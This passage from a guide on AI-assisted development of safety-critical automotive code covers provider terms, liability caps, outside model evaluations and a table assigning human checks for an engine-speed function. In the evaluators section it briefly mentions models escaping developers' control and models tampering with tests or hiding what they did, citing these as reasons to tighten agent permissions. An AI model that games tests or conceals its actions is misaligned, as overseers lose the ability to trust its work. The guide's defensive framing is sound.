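A provider's contract can restrict the use of its model for dangerous work. In 2025, Google Cloud's terms prohibited activities in which the use or failure of the service could reasonably be expected to cause death or injury. Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibited their use in operating transport technology or heavy machinery. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial terms made the customer responsible for judging whether an output was suitable and whether it needed human review. Providers change these terms often, so a company has to read the current version before starting a project.

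Such clauses fit code generation poorly. A model that drafts code for a speed check does not operate the car, and the car keeps running if the provider's service fails. But the drafted code could contribute to an injury, so a provider might argue that the customer broke the terms. The developer organisation should ask for written confirmation that it may use the model for its product, and the request should name the highest integrity level involved.

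Contracts also limit what a customer can recover, often to the amount it paid in the previous 12 months. If a company paid €200,000 for the model in that period and then has to recall 100,000 cars at €100 each, it can recover at most 2% of the €10 million cost, and only if it can show that the provider broke the contract. The EU directive's ban on such limits protects injured people, not business customers.

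### What outside evaluators of models examine

Some organisations test the most capable models independently of the companies that build them. METR, a research nonprofit, studies whether models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by escaping their developers' control. One of its main measures is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete by itself with a 50% success rate. This measure is very useful for tracking progress in AI, but 50% is far too low a success rate for deciding whether to trust a function.

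A developer organisation can still use some of this work. If evaluators find that a model tampers with tests or hides what it did, the team has good reason to tighten the agent's permissions. But evaluators don't test the model with the team's prompts, compiler and requirements, and they never see the finished product. A model that poses no catastrophic risk can therefore still make coding errors such as `rpm > 800`.

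The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar limit. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. These four responsibilities concern systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, so they wouldn't normally cover a fault in one customer's engine controller.

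### Responsibilities for the engine-speed function

The table assumes that a supplier develops the ASIL D function, E-17 prompts the model, and E-31 reviews the code. A model may help with any of the work, but a person does every independent check and every acceptance. The head of development accepts the final release but can't overrule a rejection by the assessor.

| Check | Who does the work | Independent checker | Evidence | Final acceptance |
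|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements are clear and cover the hazards | Requirements engineer | Safety engineer from another department | Approved text of ENG-112 and ENG-115, with reasons for each decision | Safety manager |
| The model may draft this function | Software lead | Safety engineer from another team | Hazard analysis, tool classification and the provider's written permission | Safety manager |
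| The model version is good enough to use | Tools engineer | Engineer who marks results without knowing who wrote the code | Trial results with an upper bound on the failure rate | Software lead |
| The code meets the requirements | E-17, using the model | E-31 | Written reason for approval and a record of all edits | Software lead |
| The code passes static analysis | Build engineer | E-31, who examines every suppressed warning | Tool report from the official build | Software lead |
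| The tests would expose likely mistakes | Test engineer, working from the requirements | Second test engineer | Results at the speed and temperature limits and for a failed sensor, plus the mutation score | Test manager |
| The proof covers the right property | Verification engineer | Second engineer, who compares the specification with ENG-112 | Specification and proof result | Software lead |
| The log is complete and unaltered | Logging administrator from outside the project | Quality engineer | Log entries matched to merged changes, and fingerprints held by the assessor | Quality manager |
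| The function is safe to release as part of the controller | Safety manager, who assembles the safety case | Assessor at level I3 | Assessment report that recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection | Head of development |
| Faults in use lead to corrections | Customer service engineer | Safety engineer from another team | Incident reports, log searches and update records | Safety manager |
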